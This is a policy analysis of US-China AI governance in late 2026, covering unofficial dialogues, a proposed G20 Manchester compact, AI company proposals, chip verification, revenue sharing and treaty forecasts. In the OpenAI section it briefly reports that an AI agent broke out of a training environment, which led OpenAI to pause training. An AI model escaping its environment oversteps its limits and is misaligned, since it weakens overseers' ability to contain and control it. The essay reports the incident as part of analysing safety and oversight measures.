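Experts meeting unofficially can discuss ideas before governments are ready to endorse them. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held such talks on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Shortly before the September summit, two participants published proposals that The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes in detail.

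Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Without a shared definition, both governments could promise human control while giving their AI systems very different amounts of autonomy.

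Like nuclear arms control, these proposals address accidents and miscalculation. The reported versions include no data centre inspections or compute limits, and neither government has endorsed them. But Bessent's announcement in November was close to their central idea, so later papers from the same group may give an early indication of what officials are considering. A joint paper on how to count chips would be a new and encouraging sign.

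Talks about visits to nuclear facilities are closer to inspection. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea the Chinese side raised first, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*, but they have agreed on nothing so far. A visit would reveal little about AI, but it would show that both security services can tolerate foreign officials inside a sensitive building, which any trial inspection of a data centre would require.

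### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told lawmakers on 30 November that AI would be Britain's main priority during its year leading the G20. He hopes members will sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027 (AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Burnham said the UK's AI Security Institute thinks, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

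Burnham argues that Britain's relations with the United States, China and the EU make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain can also offer expertise. Its AI institute's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that the American equivalent receives.

The plan has a host and a date, but no published text. Burnham has spoken of human control "at every level" of AI development, but not of compute. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept the wording. Both have just endorsed principles that discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. The simplest test of a draft will be whether it requires governments to report anything measurable. If members had to announce every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the compact would belong in the same category as declarations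 of hardware. A general promise of human control would add little to what Trump and Xi have already said.

### What AI companies and their staff propose

Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. It had more than 1,200 signatures when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet or mention compute.

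Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter and estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed it, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it carried little risk for their staff. The signatures are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what their employers would give up.

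"Pacing" can also mean very different things. In a report on the letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and chips to safety work or to serving customers. IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this scheme. Its more useful suggestions for a treaty are to build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, set up hardware for testing inspection methods, and use the dialogue with China to prepare for verification. Funding these through Congress would be a costly step that the United States could take alone.

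Company leaders have since made more specific proposals.

| Proposal | Who would act | What it would control | Position on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US government, with other countries | Nothing yet; it asks for tools | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's essay, September | Companies and governments, eventually including China | Dangerous uses, testing, and the speed at which AI improves itself | Keep American chip restrictions; no joint limit reported |
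| OpenAI's post, November | AI companies | How far AI may exceed human abilities | No limit reported |
| White House pledge, September, with deadlines added in December | Six American companies | Internal controls and outside audits | No limit reported |

Amodei describes three levels of international agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. Amodei compares this to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each country with a deterrent. The speed of AI research is much harder to measure than the number of missiles, so countries would first need to agree on how to measure it.

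On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that come next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A perfect predictor would score 1.

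Perplexity is a weak basis for a treaty, even though it gives a single number. Companies would have to use the same test text, make sure no model had trained on it, and correct for the different ways their models divide text into tokens. Post-training can also make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Inspectors would need access to the model itself, whereas they can count chips without it.

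OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. But it reports that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. The pause is a more convincing signal than the proposal, and it would be stronger if outsiders could confirm it. They may soon be able to confirm pauses like this, because Amodei has promised independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

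The White House pledge will produce results sooner. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These measures are domestic, but the incident channel partly depends on them, because Washington can't warn Beijing about accidents that companies hide from US officials.

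### Steps towards shared revenue

Money needs separate tests, because a government can tax AI and pay its own citizens without any treaty.

| Step | What would count | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National fund enacted | A law creates the fund, and shares or money go into it | Bills and company pledges, but no American fund |
| Levy collected | A treasury receives money from AI chips or AI sales | Yes, from the American tariff on some chips bound for China |
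| Rates coordinated | Several governments adopt the same minimum tax on compute or AI sales | No; the UN's draft tax rules leave the rates blank |
| First payment abroad | People in another country receive part of the proceeds under a fixed rule | None |

The United States has started to collect a levy without creating a fund for it. The tariff on Nvidia's licensed sales to China would come to about $600 million for one recent quarter, but nobody has a right to a share of the money. More revenue of this kind would make a dividend easier to finance, but it would not bring a treaty closer, and could make one harder to reach if Washington came to depend on the income.

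Even a tiny payment abroad would be far more informative, provided it followed a rule. If Congress sent 1% of that quarter's tariff revenue to a fund for poor countries, the fund would receive $6 million, less than a tenth of a cent for each person in the world. But the payment would establish that foreigners have a claim on AI revenue. A single aid grant of $100 million would help the recipients more but set a much weaker precedent.

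### Signs of movement away

Washington tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit. Tighter controls are the most visible sign of rivalry, but they don't necessarily count against an agreement. IFP recommends both stricter controls and joint preparation for verification, arguing that a larger lead would give the United States more time and leverage. It would be discouraging if Washington refused to discuss the controls even in exchange for limits that inspectors could check.

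Trump has also announced penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. If he follows through, more of the world's AI compute will be under one government, which would make it easier to count. But other countries would have less to gain from cooperation, because several plans offer them data centres in return for joining.

China's progress in making its own chips would weaken the main threat behind most proposals, which is to withhold chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American controls to speed up China's progress. A good indicator is Huawei's output of computing power, which Epoch AI expected to be under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. If it reached 25%, inspectors could no longer rely on checking a few factories outside China, and the threat to withhold chips would be much weaker. But China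 might accept equal limits more readily if it had nearly caught up, since they would no longer keep it in second place.

Any limit would be harder to enforce if training needed less compute. The figure to watch is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, which Scher and colleagues assume falls to a third of its previous value each year. If it fell to a tenth each year for several years, a cap could be out of date before governments signed it. Better ways to spread one training run over many small sites would also make limits harder to enforce, because small sites are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

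The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop too, the talks were probably only part of the wider improvement in relations. If the talks continue through a new tariff fight, both governments must value them for their own sake.

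### Forecasts of a treaty

The longest-running forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. The question is whether the United States and China will have joined, by various years, an AI regulation treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* shows the estimates in October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) those in July 2025, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* those in August 2025.

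| Date of forecast | Treaty by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not shown |

All three forecasts are older than the 2026 talks, so they are better as a starting point than as a current estimate. Their wording is also broad enough to count a treaty that only monitored AI development, so the chance of one that limits compute must be lower. The August figures imply that if there is no treaty by 2030, the chance of one in the following five years is about 11% (9 percentage points out of the remaining 84).

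In a separate Metaculus forecast in June 2026, 106 forecasters put the chance that the United States will restrict compute capacity before 2050 at 39.9%. The two forecasts cover very different periods, but a domestic restriction is also easier to achieve because it needs no foreign consent.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has questions that fit the steps better. Bettors there give a 25% chance that the official US–China dialogue will commit to a shared safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027 (Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*). They give a 34% chance that by 2030 both countries will sign an AI treaty, possibly non-binding, that uses verification features built into chips (Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*). Hardly anyone has bet on either question. The second estimate looks too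 high because it is twice the last Metaculus figure for a treaty of any kind, though Metaculus may not count non-binding ones.

Some people became more hopeful during 2026. Kokotajlo, who had helped put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, raised his estimates of the better outcomes after the employees' letter. The letter seems a reasonable basis for thinking American companies were more likely to support a slowdown, but it provided almost no information about what Beijing would accept.

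### Which news would matter most

An exchange of hardware declarations should change estimates of how close an agreement is more than any other step that could plausibly happen soon. It would give each country useful information about the other's strength, and both could check the lists against satellite images and sales records. A Chinese declaration would be especially informative because outside estimates of China's compute are so uncertain. If the list included smuggled chips, China would be admitting to something it could easily have hidden.

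A joint inspection of one ordinary data centre would be a sign that an agreement is getting closer. It would reveal few secrets if the site were small and did routine work, but both governments would have to settle who may enter, what equipment they may bring and what they may take away. They would have to settle the same questions for thousands of sites under a full treaty.

Bad news could be just as informative. If one country discovered that the other had concealed a serious AI accident, the incident channel would have failed at the easiest task proposed for it. Observers should then become much more doubtful about declarations of chips, which countries would be more tempted to falsify.

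Trump expects Xi to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Another promise there to keep humans in control should hardly change anyone's estimate of how close an agreement is. An instruction to officials to start discussing how to count chips would be a stronger sign, even if it were only a sentence in a communiqué, because it would put compute on the agenda for the first time.
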